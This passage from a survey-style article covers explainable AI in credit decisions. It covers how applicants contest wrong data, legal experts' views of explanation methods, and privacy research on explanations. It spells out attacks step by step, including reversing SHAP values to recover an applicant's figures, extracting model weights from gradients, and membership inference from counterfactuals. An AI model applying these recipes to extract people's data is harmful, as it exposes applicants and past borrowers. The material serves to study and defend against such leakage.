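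The remaining ground is wrong data. It is the easiest for an applicant to prove, and it leaves the bank with the weakest reply.

### Someone else's missed payment

Suppose the applicant has never missed a payment, and the missed payment in the file belongs to another person with the same name, a kind of mix-up that Freiesleben and colleagues mention. With the correct data, the score rises from 36 to 46, so the bank should have approved the loan. If the applicant can prove that the entry is wrong, the bank can defend its refusal only by arguing that its own formula is unreliable.

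Whether the applicant ever discovers the mistake depends on what the bank sends:

| What the bank sends | Would the applicant find the mistake? |
|---|---|
| "You would have been approved with an income of €42,000" | No. They would probably look for a better-paid job. |
| The formula and the pass mark | Only if they worked out their own score, got 46 and asked why the bank had refused them |
| SHAP values of −2 for income, −2 for debt and −5 for missed payments | Probably, if they understood that someone with no missed payments should have a positive value |
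| "You would have been approved without the missed payment" | Yes |
| The data used: income €38,000, debt €6,000, one missed payment | Yes, and they would not need to understand the model |

The applicant needed to see the data more than the weights. They also had no need to know whose payment it was.

Most of the other approaches would have missed the error. The formula could pass every test of accuracy and fairness, and the cryptographic proof would correctly confirm that the data on file gave a score of 36. Górski's kind of justification would have exposed the error, but only because it includes the payment and its date.

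Once the applicant has found an error, they need to know whether correcting it would change the decision. If the bank had instead recorded an income of 38,000 euros when it was really 39,000, the correct score would be 37 and the loan would still be refused. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, meaning permission to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. The applicant could then try the correct figures before deciding whether to dispute the decision.

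Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some claim to all this. Under Recital 71, companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors, and the right to express a view could cover facts that the model left out. What-if access has less support, since the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment did not give people a right to test an explanation against the model. They concede that training many models and reading every submission would be expensive, and that what-if access might expose company secrets. But they doubt that a bank should automate decisions at all if it can't give people a real chance to contest them.

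### How legal experts judged four explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked experts on data protection law what they thought of explanations for a refused loan. The participants took the role of a bank's internal legal consultant. The bank's model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), was right in about 81.5% of cases. The researchers contacted about thirty experts, received nine completed questionnaires and held six interviews.

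All participants saw a global SHAP chart, which ranks the inputs by their overall importance to the model. Each also saw two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the individual customer, a table of counterfactuals from the program DICE, and a pair of rules from the program LORE. One LORE rule gives the reason for the refusal, and the other describes how to get a different result.

- **Global SHAP** did worst. Participants found it unclear and thought that it would not help a customer contest the decision. One said that it did not seem possible to build a coherent argument from it.
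- **Local SHAP** divided them on whether a customer could use it to contest the refusal. One thought that it would at least show customers where to inquire further, but another found it "too difficult for me".
- **DICE** was the only one that a small majority considered suitable for contesting a decision. One participant pointed out that customers could use it to verify that the bank had entered their data correctly.
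- **LORE** drew the most varied opinions, from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the others.

Most participants thought none of the four let a customer check whether the decision was lawful and fair, though opinions on LORE were more mixed. Several asked for plain text instead of charts.

The three local explanations came with the customer's own data, while the global chart did not. This may partly explain why participants found the global chart least useful for contesting a decision, although the chart also differed in other ways. The study had only nine participants and four sets of answers about LORE, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong with an explanation than of which method is best.

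State and colleagues also varied whether the model had been right to reject the customer. The experts' answers were almost the same in both cases. One said that the information they needed was "a matter of model, not the result". This suggests that the experts had the same use for an explanation whether or not the bank had made a mistake. It does not show that they would have failed to spot a wrong refusal, because the researchers had asked them to assess the explanations.

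Experiments on whether explanations help people spot errors are not encouraging either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing a model's formula could make people worse at correcting an obviously bad prediction. In a study by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o's explanations led participants to follow its predictions more often, apparently including wrong ones. But those participants were judging apartments or people they knew nothing else about. Someone refused a loan knows whether they missed a payment, so to spot an error they may only need to learn that the bank thinks they did.

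The gap between legal requirements and technical methods goes beyond lending. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements for explanations from several fields of European law, including data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company managers. Each field required different properties, and existing methods did not fully satisfy any of them. The main shortcomings were that the methods did not guarantee correct explanations or show how much confidence to place in them.

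*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by translating the AI Act's demands into properties such as faithfulness and robustness, and ranking methods by how well they provide them. It also notes that legal explanations may sometimes be written for an "average" customer rather than the individual. A bank that followed this standard might leave out the individual details that would show that a customer's record is wrong.

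### What explanations can still do

None of the alternatives makes explanations unnecessary. An audit can show that the bank's model treats groups fairly, but not why the bank refused a particular applicant or whether that applicant's file was correct. People also expect a human official to give reasons, even if the official is usually right. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by a team of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, recommends that AI be held, for now, to a standard of explanation similar to that for humans. It finds that this should generally be technically feasible, though sometimes burdensome.

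Explanations can also show people where to look, as Wachter and colleagues argued. The applicant in the loan example had only three facts to check, but few people would find the error in a list of 200 without a counterfactual that pointed to it. The theorems of Freiesleben and colleagues do not rule out this use, because the proof of the mistake comes from the bank statement and the counterfactual only helps the applicant find it. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that signs of an error nearby can be a starting point for contesting a decision.

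Their own proposal is also closer to an explanation than their title suggests. An applicant with what-if access who removes the missed payment and sees the score rise to 46 has produced a counterfactual explanation, though the applicant, instead of the bank, chose which change to test.

Contesting decisions is only one reason to require explanations. Maxwell and Dumas (2023), in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, find five purposes in European and French law, including control over a system's performance and the transparency of public administration. Regulators, judges and the staff who operate a system need explanations too. A method may help a bank's engineers find a fault that affects thousands of people, even if it is useless to someone who was refused a loan.

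*A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* cites Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's warning about a "transparency fallacy", since people often do not want a decision explained but wish it had never happened. This is a reason to connect explanations to a way of reversing decisions, and to do so early. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in the courts, argues that the right to an explanation should oblige courts to prepare for challenges while developing a system. A bank that did the same would store the source of every entry from the start, because the source may be impossible to reconstruct once an applicant complains.

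Good evidence of a mistake helps an applicant only if someone acts on it. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and so gains from correcting mistakes. They acknowledge that many disputes are more adversarial, and that their framework does not settle who should provide the evidence or mediate. A bank may find it cheaper to lose one good customer than to investigate a complaint, and the credit agency that supplied the record may insist that the record is accurate. In that case the applicant needs a regulator or a court that can demand the original record and order the bank to reconsider.

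## What personal data explanations and internals disclose

A bank may settle an applicant's dispute over a missed payment by explaining that it belongs to another customer with the same name, but this also reveals that the other customer missed a payment. Most disclosures are harder to spot because the personal data aren't stated in the explanation and have to be inferred from it.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which researchers used explanations to attack a model or the privacy of the people in its data. In 13 studies, researchers tried to build a working copy of the model (model extraction). In nine, they tried to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data (membership inference). In four, they tried to reconstruct all or part of a private record (model inversion). These counts add up to 26 because one study covers both extraction and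 membership inference.

### Whose data

A letter explaining a loan refusal can harm the applicant if an employer or a thief reads it. It may also reveal information about past borrowers whose records are in the training data.

Oksuz and colleagues criticize many studies for describing the attacker's situation only as a "black box". They want researchers to specify who requests the explanation, whose record it describes and who is attacking. In membership inference, the attacker usually has a person's record already and wants to know whether the model was trained on it, while in many inversion attacks the attacker uses someone's explanation to try to recover the record behind it.

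### Working backwards from SHAP values

Suppose a stranger sees the applicant's SHAP values, which are −2 for income, −2 for debt and −5 for missed payments, but not the figures behind them. Each value is the formula's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's figure and the average. Anyone who knows the weights and averages can therefore reverse the calculation:

figure = average + SHAP value ÷ weight

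- Income: 40 + (−2 ÷ 1) = 38
- Debt: 5 + (−2 ÷ −2) = 6
- Missed payments: 0.5 + (−5 ÷ −10) = 1

The results are exact. Keeping the formula secret would not protect the applicant for long, because the stranger could send the bank two invented applications and ask for explanations:

| Invented application | SHAP value for income | For debt | For missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 2, no missed payments | +10 | +6 | +5 |
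| Income 30, debt 8, two missed payments | −10 | −6 | −15 |

Income and its SHAP value are both 20 lower in the second application, so income's weight is 1. A SHAP value of +10 at an income of 50 then means that the average income is 40. The same steps give the weights and averages for debt and missed payments.

Real models are rarely this simple, and programs often only estimate SHAP values. In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) tested whether the attack still works on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They trained their own models on public and synthetic datasets, including one about credit card customers. They requested explanations for records they already had and trained a small neural network to turn explanations back into inputs. With 100 such requests, the network could reconstruct other people's records with an average error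 of 10% of each input's range.

Another version of the attack needs no real records to learn from. It sends random inputs and looks for places where an input and its SHAP value rise or fall together linearly. It recovered at least 30% of the inputs, with an average error of 14%. Luo and colleagues later removed a theorem from the paper because its proof contained an error, but the attacks do not depend on it.

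The inputs that mattered most to a model were the easiest to recover. In the credit card data, estimates of the most influential input were off by about 6% of its range, compared with 28% for an input that hardly affected the model. This is because SHAP measures how much each input affects the score, so an input with a large effect shows up clearly in the explanation.

If the bank's letter lists the applicant's data, a thief can just read it. The attack matters when someone has removed the data and assumes that the remaining numbers are harmless. Luo and colleagues suggest that a company might send explanations to an outside firm for analysis, or customers might share theirs on social media.

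Removing a sensitive input from the model does not always help either. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study by Duddu and Boutet, who inferred attributes such as race and sex from explanations, even when the model had not used those attributes. This was possible because the explanations showed how other, correlated inputs affected the model's output. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that such attacks threaten current users of a system, while membership inference threatens only people in the training data.

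### How an attacker gets an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues identify five routes by which an attacker can obtain an explanation. The loan example has an equivalent for each:

| Route | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| The target releases it | The bank explains its decision on an application that the attacker sent |
| The attacker derives it | The attacker collects the bank's decisions on many invented applications and runs LIME on them |
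| Secondary disclosure | Someone steals the applicant's letter, or the applicant posts it online |
| Privileged access | An employee looks up how much each past borrower influenced the model |
| A released global artifact | The bank publishes a readable imitation of its whole model |

Luo and colleagues' attack uses two of these routes. The attacker practises on explanations the service releases, then applies the method to a report meant for someone else.

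### What counterfactuals disclose about the model

The bank's letter might say that an income 4,000 euros higher or a debt 2,000 euros lower would have led to approval. Either change would have raised the score by the same amount, so the applicant can tell that a euro of debt counts twice as much as a euro of income. The letter might add that the applicant would have qualified without the missed payment. The applicant doesn't know how far above the pass mark the score would then have been, so they can tell only that the missed payment lowered it by at least as much as 4,000 euros of extra income would have raised it.

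The applicant can use this letter to learn something about a neighbour without seeing the neighbour's file. If the applicant guesses that the bank uses a simple weighted sum of these three inputs, they can work out a rule for people with one missed payment. The bank approves them if their income minus twice their debt, in thousands of euros, is at least 30, since 42 − 12 = 30. Suppose the neighbour earns 45,000 euros, owes 7,000 and was also refused. The rule gives 45 − 14 = 31, so one missed payment would not have led to a refusal, and the neighbour must have missed at least two.

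A gradient discloses more than a counterfactual because it lists how the score changes with every input. For the bank's formula the gradient is 1, −2 and −10, which are the weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that gradients also give away neural networks with one hidden layer, under certain assumptions. Such a network has the form

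f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(aᵢ · x, 0)

Here aᵢ lists the weights that neuron i gives to the inputs, and wᵢ is the weight of that neuron in the output. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network is a weighted sum like the credit formula, so its gradient doesn't change. When one neuron switches on or off, the gradient jumps by wᵢaᵢ or −wᵢaᵢ. The attack works like this:

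1. Find two inputs with different gradients.
2. Keep halving the distance between them until only one neuron switches on the way from one to the other.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other to get that neuron's weights, except for their sign.
4. Repeat for every neuron, then use the network's outputs to work out the signs.

With h neurons this takes about h log h queries, no matter how many inputs the network has.

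Milli and colleagues also tried to copy larger networks by training a new one to match the gradients of the original. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, building a copy with 95% accuracy took 10 gradients, or 1,000 queries that returned only the answer. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. The explanation service in these experiments was hypothetical, and a bank that writes letters in plain words would not disclose full gradients.

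Counterfactuals can be enough to copy some models too. Oksuz and colleagues report an attack on a model of census incomes. After 1,000 queries, the copy gave the same answer as the original about 93% of the time. In a later study, researchers recovered decision trees exactly from counterfactuals that were as close as possible to the original input.

A copied model is mainly a commercial loss to its owner. It also makes attacks on people's privacy easier, because the attacker can test any number of guesses about a person on the copy without the owner noticing.

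### Who was in the training data

The fact that a person's record was in a dataset is often sensitive in itself. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that classifies types of cancer, where anyone in the training data is probably a patient. Similarly, if a lender trained a model only on customers with payment problems, knowing that someone was in the training data would reveal that they had such problems.

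Membership inference works because models tend to be more certain about the records they were trained on. Training pushes the decision boundary, where the answer changes from refusal to approval, away from those records. Close to the boundary, a small change in an input can change the output a lot, so the gradient contains large numbers. Far from the boundary, the numbers are usually small.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, turned this into a test. They calculated how much the numbers in an explanation vary,

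Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)²

where φᵢ is the number for input i and φ̄ is the average of these numbers. If the result is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train similar models on similar data and see which value works best there.

The test would fail on the bank's formula because the gradient is 1, −2 and −10 for everyone. One gradient reveals the whole formula but provides no evidence about whether a particular person was in the training data.

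In Shokri and colleagues' experiments, half of the records came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gradients revealed membership for two of the six datasets:

| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 97% | 29% | No |
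| Small photographs, 10 categories | 93% | 53% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |
| Diabetes patients | 64% | 61% | No |

A model that is more accurate on its training data than on new data has partly memorised the training data instead of learning general patterns. The census and diabetes models had little or no gap between the two accuracy figures, so an attacker could find little. But the test failed on photographs despite a large gap, because their gradients varied too much from one picture to the next.

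Shokri and colleagues had no success attacking LIME explanations, but this turned out to reflect their method. Hamdache and colleagues treat LIME's simple local model as if it were the real one, and calculate how far a person's record is from the point where the decision would change. They report success rates of up to 0.95. The attacker needs about 30 records whose membership in the training data is already known, and then one query for each new person. Their result shows that an explanation is not safe just because one attack on it has failed.

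A counterfactual measures the distance to the decision boundary more directly. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) guessed that a person had been in the training data if their counterfactual was far from their own record. They also tried comparing that distance with the distances from models trained without that person. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) applies a similar comparison to the variance of feature attributions.

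Pawelczyk and colleagues got their best result on data about home equity loans, with an AUC of 0.679, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On census and diabetes data, no version of the attack scored above 0.511. The best result came from reversing the rule, so that a short distance counted as evidence of membership. The program that produced those counterfactuals had learned to generate realistic records, which tend to resemble the program's training data. An attacker would have to know whether to reverse the rule.

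An average such as the AUC can hide a greater risk to a few people. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of people outside the training data, the same attack correctly flagged 5.13% of those in it. About 84% of its flags would be correct if half of the people tested were in the training data, but only about 5% would be if one in a hundred were.

### Explanations that show real records

When a bank explains refusing a loan by citing a similar borrower who defaulted, leaving out that borrower's name gives them only limited protection, because a colleague who knows what they earned and owed could recognise them and learn about the default.

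Shokri and colleagues tested explanations that list the training records with the most influence on a prediction. An attacker can enter a person's record and see whether the explanation lists it. If it does, the record must have been in the training data, because the explanation lists only training records. The researchers trained each logistic regression model on 2,000 records and had each explanation list five. The explanation listed the person's own record for 21% of people in the census training data and 63% of patients in the hospital training data.

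Another attack was designed to recover whole datasets by choosing inputs on which the records already seen had no influence, so that new records would appear. It recovered 1,790 of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, but only 4% to 5% of the census and hospital records. Entering each recovered record as a new query worked better on the census and hospital data.

People with unusual records were often more exposed because those records influence the model more. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital data, and the explanations revealed all of them. In the census data, the explanations revealed 40% of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, nearly twice the average, but only 16% of Black people. Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They also find it troubling that explanations meant partly to protect minorities from biased models may expose them.

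### How much the explanation adds

Some of these attacks would have worked without an explanation. Oksuz and colleagues therefore propose to measure the difference:

added leakage = success with the explanation − success without it

The attacker must have the same background knowledge and the same number of queries in both cases. In the SHAP example, the stranger would know at most that the bank had refused the applicant without the explanation, so almost all of the leakage comes from the explanation.

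Few studies make this comparison cleanly. Oksuz and colleagues cite one extraction study that did, in which explanations improved the copied model's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points for handwritten digits and 9.25 points for small photographs. They contrast this with a membership attack by Liu and others, which reached an AUC between 0.915 and 0.931 by altering the parts of a picture that the explanation marked as most or least important. A version that ignored the explanation also did much better than older attacks, so part of the improvement came from how the attack altered the pictures.

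Shokri and colleagues found that an attacker who already knows how wrong the model's prediction was for a record gains nothing detectable from the explanation. To know the error, the attacker must know the true outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. Explanations are therefore most useful to attackers who have little other information.

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. They cite *DeepLeak* (2026), which tested 15 explanation methods and found that properties such as an explanation's sensitivity predict leakage better than the type of method does. The experiments described here took place in laboratories. Even Luo and colleagues, who used commercial services, attacked models they had trained themselves. The experiments show that applicants could be attacked in these ways, but not how often anyone has tried.

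### Personal data in models that people can read

A simple published model usually discloses little about individuals. The credit formula consists of a few numbers that summarise all the bank's past borrowers, so it would be hard to work out anything about any one borrower from a weight of −2.

Readable models can reveal more when they are more flexible. For example, a GAM's curve might turn upwards at five missed payments because one past borrower missed that many and still repaid. Someone who knows how many payments that borrower missed, and suspects that no one else missed as many, could infer from the curve that the borrower repaid the loan. But an auditor needs to see the same bend to correct it.

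An interpretable model that imitates a black box can disclose more than the black box itself. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study by Naretto and others in which membership inference, which tests whether a person's record was in the training data, worked better against the imitation. The leakage depended on how closely the imitation followed the original and how much of its training data it had memorised. An attacker can also study a published imitation for as long as they like, whereas a bank that gives explanations on request can notice an unusual number of requests.

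### Personal data in weights and activations

Some models contain training records outright. A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by looking up similar past cases, so it has to store them. Some support vector machines store the training records that determine their decision boundary. Anyone who has a copy of such a model also has those records.

A neural network's weights can be enough to reconstruct some of its training data. Niv Haim and colleagues showed this in 2022 with small image classifiers. They searched for images that would explain why training had ended at those particular weights, and recovered a substantial share of the real training images. Their result doesn't show that the same could be done with a large language model, which has far more training data.

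Access to internals can also improve membership inference. Hamdache and colleagues cite a finding by Nasr and others that gradients and intermediate-layer activations revealed more about membership than the model's outputs did. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability need this kind of access.

Activations also contain data about the people who use a model. In 2025 Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, in standard language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations. They found no matches in billions of comparisons across six models, and wrote a program that recovers the exact prompt from its activations. If a bank deleted applicants' letters but kept the activations so that auditors could examine them with probes, the letters could still be recovered. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders could also disclose some of what the activations contain.

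Internals may disclose information that nobody entered. If Lindsey and colleagues' prompt about the pregnant woman had described a real patient, the attribution graph would have contained a possible diagnosis, preeclampsia. A researcher might have published the graph without realising that it contained medical data.

### When a model counts as personal data

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model itself, so a bank would need a legal basis for keeping it or passing it to an auditor. If it doesn't, the GDPR still covers the data the bank collected for training and the applications the model processes, but not the model.

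The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this question in an opinion in December 2024. It rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and told authorities to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be very unlikely:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data from the model
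- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board's list of attacks that a model should withstand includes membership inference and model inversion.

By this standard, the credit formula would probably count as anonymous and a nearest-neighbour model would not. Many neural networks fall in between, and whether they count as anonymous may depend on what the bank releases along with its decisions. A model that resists attack when it returns only "approve" or "refuse" might become vulnerable if it also returns gradients or the most influential records.

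The Board's test concerns people in the training data, so it does not cover the applicant whose SHAP values a stranger reversed. The bank may never have trained its model on that applicant's record. But the SHAP values are personal data as long as someone can link them to the applicant, so the bank has to protect them even after removing the income, debt and missed payment from the report.

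## Whether disclosure can be limited without emptying the explanation

When a bank explains a decision with SHAP values, a value of −5 can show the applicant that a missed payment counted against them. A stranger who sees that value and knows the bank's formula can also work out that the applicant missed a payment. Researchers disagree about whether a bank can prevent that inference and still give the applicant a useful explanation.

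Some hold that explanation and privacy conflict. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (Allana, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) calls the conflict inherent, because adding explanations to a system can make it leak personal data. Others think engineers can manage the conflict by removing the part of an explanation an attacker uses and keeping the part a person reads. Most experiments on safeguards make this assumption.

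Data protection law suggests that explanation and privacy mostly support each other. Privacy in this sense includes control over one's own data, and an applicant can't correct a false record without knowing that the bank used it. This argument is convincing for the applicant's own file, but less so for the past borrowers whose records trained the model, because they gain nothing from an explanation sent to the applicant.

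### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change what an organisation releases. Let x and y be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as a program that calculates SHAP values and adds random noise. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

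A smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's record as without it. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000. Differentially private methods for training neural networks usually satisfy a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a tiny number δ to the right-hand side.

Differential privacy directly limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker wrongly flags 0.1% of the people who were not in the training data. Leaving δ aside, the attacker can correctly flag at most e^ε × 0.1% of those who were, which is 0.27% if ε is 1. If ε is 8, the formula gives 298%, so it sets no limit.

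A common method is to add Laplace noise, which is as likely to be positive as negative. Its average size is

largest change that one record could make ÷ ε

Suppose no past borrower's record could change the applicant's three SHAP values by more than 0.05 each, or 0.15 in total. With ε = 1, the bank would add noise with an average size of 0.15 to each value. The letter might then give −2.1, −1.9 and −5.2 instead of −2, −2 and −5, a difference too small to matter to the applicant.

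Hiding the applicant's own missed payment from a stranger takes far more noise. The SHAP value is −5 with one missed payment and +5 with none, a difference of 10, so with ε = 1 the noise has an average size of 10. The published value then has the wrong sign with probability

½ × e^(−5/10) ≈ 0.30

A stranger who took a negative value to mean a missed payment would still be right 70% of the time, and the applicant would receive the same unreliable number. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the −5 is the applicant's clue that the file is wrong. With the noise, 30% of such letters would show a positive value and hide the error. An applicant who saw a negative value couldn't tell whether the file was wrong or the noise was large.

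The bank would also have to send the same noisy letter every time the applicant asked. Oksuz and colleagues warn that attackers can combine repeated noisy explanations, and averaging 100 letters, each with fresh noise, would cut the noise to a tenth.

### Private training

A bank can instead add the noise while it trains the model. The guarantee then covers any explanation computed from the model alone, however many letters the bank sends. But many methods also consult real records when they explain a decision, and *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) points out that those records need their own protection. With these methods, the privacy loss adds up across letters. By the simplest accounting, 1,000 letters with an ε of 0.01 each have a total ε of 10.

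Patel and colleagues reduce this cost by reusing earlier private explanations when a similar case comes up. For their basic method, they prove that the noise adds an error of at most a multiple of

√n ÷ (m × ε)

where n is the number of inputs and m is the number of records the program consults (a logarithm is left out). A bank with three inputs and 100,000 records could therefore afford strong protection, while a clinic with 500 inputs and 200 patients probably couldn't.

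Private training does not protect a new applicant, whose record was never in the training data. Allana and colleagues tested this by trying to infer people's sex, race or age from explanations of four models, including one trained on records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Private training weakened the attack in only 44% of cases, and training on synthetic records weakened it in 48%. Adding noise to the finished explanations weakened it in all but nine of 128 cases, by up to 49%.

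Private training also reduced accuracy on the credit card data, from 75% to 63% with ε near 1 and to 38% with ε near 0.01. Even 75% was poor, since a model that predicted no defaults would have been right for about 78% of the customers.

In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) tested whether private training still protects the training records when a service also offers counterfactuals. One of their datasets contains 14,980 brainwave (EEG) readings, which a model uses to predict whether a person's eyes are open. The attacker learns to recognise training records by practising on imitation models.

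| Training | Model's accuracy | Attack's accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack's accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| Private, ε = 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |
| Private, ε = 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| Private, ε = 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| Private, ε = 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |

With ε = 3, the developer would give up nine points of accuracy and get no protection from an attacker who has counterfactuals. One likely reason is that the program used the original training data to produce the counterfactuals, a use that the model's privacy guarantee doesn't cover. The low figures for ε = 1 are less reassuring than they look, because an attacker who is right 26% of the time on a yes-or-no question would be right 74% of the time if they knew to reverse every guess.

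Private training can also disturb the explanations. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) found that private training significantly changed which inputs ranked as most important in every tree-based model tested. *HXAI* (2026), a study of electricity grids, reports that adding noise centrally to SHAP values often changed their order and flipped their signs, as in the loan example.

Allana, Fletcher and colleagues had better results with a forest of decision trees. A program picks the questions in each tree at random, without looking at anyone's data, so only the answers at the ends of the branches need protective noise. To explain a decision, a second program selects accurate trees with short rules and merges their conditions, such as "salary > 20K", into one list. Under strong privacy guarantees, membership attacks did no better than guessing, and in larger forests the lists stayed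 consistent with those from a forest without noise. This result weakens the paper's claim that the conflict between privacy and explanation is inherent, at least for the people in the training data.

### Counterfactuals that fit several people

A counterfactual can expose a past borrower if a program copies it from that borrower's record. Suppose the nearest approved borrower had an income of 42, a debt of 6 and one missed payment, and nobody else had the same three figures. A letter giving those figures as a target would describe a real person. To prevent this, the bank can release only counterfactuals that fit at least k people, for example by replacing exact figures with ranges.

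If five approved borrowers had incomes of 41 to 45, debts of 5 to 7 and one missed payment, the bank could release those ranges with k = 5. But an applicant who reached an income of 41 and still had a debt of 6 and one missed payment would score 20 + 41 − 12 − 10 = 39, and the bank would refuse them again. The bank could instead release only ranges in which everyone qualifies, such as an income of at least 44 and a debt of at most 7, but the applicant would then aim for an income 2,000 euros higher than they need.

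*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found that even with k = 2, the rule greatly reduced the share of counterfactuals that changed the decision, although in most cases it protected sensitive attributes better. A bank can avoid copying anyone's record by calculating the target from its formula, as in "an income of 42 would have been enough", but the distance to that target may still give clues about who was in the training data.

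### Coarser and sparser explanations

*DeepLeak*, published in January 2026, tests simpler changes to the explanation itself. Applied to the SHAP values of −2, −2 and −5, they might work like this:

1. Clipping limits extreme values. With a limit of 4, the result is −2, −2 and −4.
2. Masking sets weak values to zero. With a threshold of 3, the result is 0, 0 and −4.
3. Noise then changes each number slightly, for example to 0.2, −0.1 and −4.1.

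For methods with adjustable settings, the software searches for settings that leak less, such as dividing a picture into fewer patches before running SHAP.

The experiments covered 15 explanation methods and three collections of images. The main measure was the share of training images that an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. This share fell from 28.8% to 0.3% for SHAP on traffic signs, but only from 45.4% to 14.2% for anchors on one set of photographs. Overall, the changes cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%.

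These safeguards carry no mathematical guarantee, so a new attack might defeat them. They also remove facts from the explanation. After masking, the applicant would see that the missed payment mattered most but not that income and debt had counted at all, even though the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment entitles people to know which of their data the company used.

### Training against the attack

The attack by Liu and others, which alters the parts of a picture that an explanation marks as important, works because the model's confidence then tends to fall further for pictures from the training data. Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, run a version of this attack during training and penalise the model for reacting to it:

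total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (shift in predictions + β × variation in the fall in confidence)

The attack's balanced accuracy fell from 62–87% to 52–60%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. The model's own accuracy fell from 84% to 77% on one set of photographs and from 48% to 42% on a harder one.

Sharma and colleagues present this as far less damaging to accuracy than private training, which cut accuracy on the first set of photographs from 84% to 40% in their tests, even with ε = 100. But *DeepLeak* reports a loss of only 10% on the same collection with a far stricter ε of 8. The loss evidently depends heavily on how developers carry out private training, so a comparison with one version that performed badly is weak evidence about the method in general.

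### What the studies mean by utility

An applicant needs an explanation to find a mistake, contest the decision or plan a change. The studies measure something else:

| Study | Measure of a good explanation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepLeak* | It changes little when the input changes slightly | Whether it says anything about the individual |
| Sharma and colleagues | Among other measures, its heat map resembles the original one | Whether the map still reflects what the model does |
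| Ezzeddine and colleagues | The counterfactual changes few inputs, and by small amounts | Whether a person can make the changes |
| Allana and colleagues | Its scores match the effect of removing inputs | Whether a reader could spot a wrong entry |

A bank that sent every applicant the same letter would get a perfect score on the measure in *DeepLeak*. The letter would never change, and it would reveal nothing about anyone. Adding only random noise to one type of heat map improved its measured utility by 88%. *DeepLeak* uses this measure because an alternative based on faithfulness gave very different ranges for different methods, but an applicant still learns almost nothing from the 3.3% figure.

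The results for TIER are more worrying. Faithfulness correlation, which is 1 when an explanation's scores match the effects of removing inputs, started between 0 and 0.11 and ended between −0.07 and 0.04. Sharma and colleagues call the drop "an intentional byproduct" and stress that by one measure most of the new heat maps closely resembled the old ones. But a map that looks the same and no longer reflects the model would mislead a refused applicant. By another measure, which compares local structure, the new SHAP maps were not very similar to the old ones.

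Allana and colleagues found that faithfulness stayed mostly stable when they added noise to explanations, even though the same noise often made their attack little better than guessing. Random noise affects useful information as well as sensitive information, so the faithfulness measure probably missed some of the damage.

None of these studies had people use the protected explanations. Ezzeddine and colleagues call for such tests. *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025), which proposes another training penalty, leaves users' understanding to future work. An experiment could add a false missed payment to some people's files, send half of them a letter with a protected explanation and the rest an ordinary letter, and count how many in each group noticed the error.

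### Limits on queries

A bank can limit how many explanations each person may request. Oksuz and colleagues report that this slows attacks that need many queries, but some attacks need very few queries, and an attacker can spread requests over several identities. The stranger who recovered the credit formula from SHAP values needed only two invented applications.

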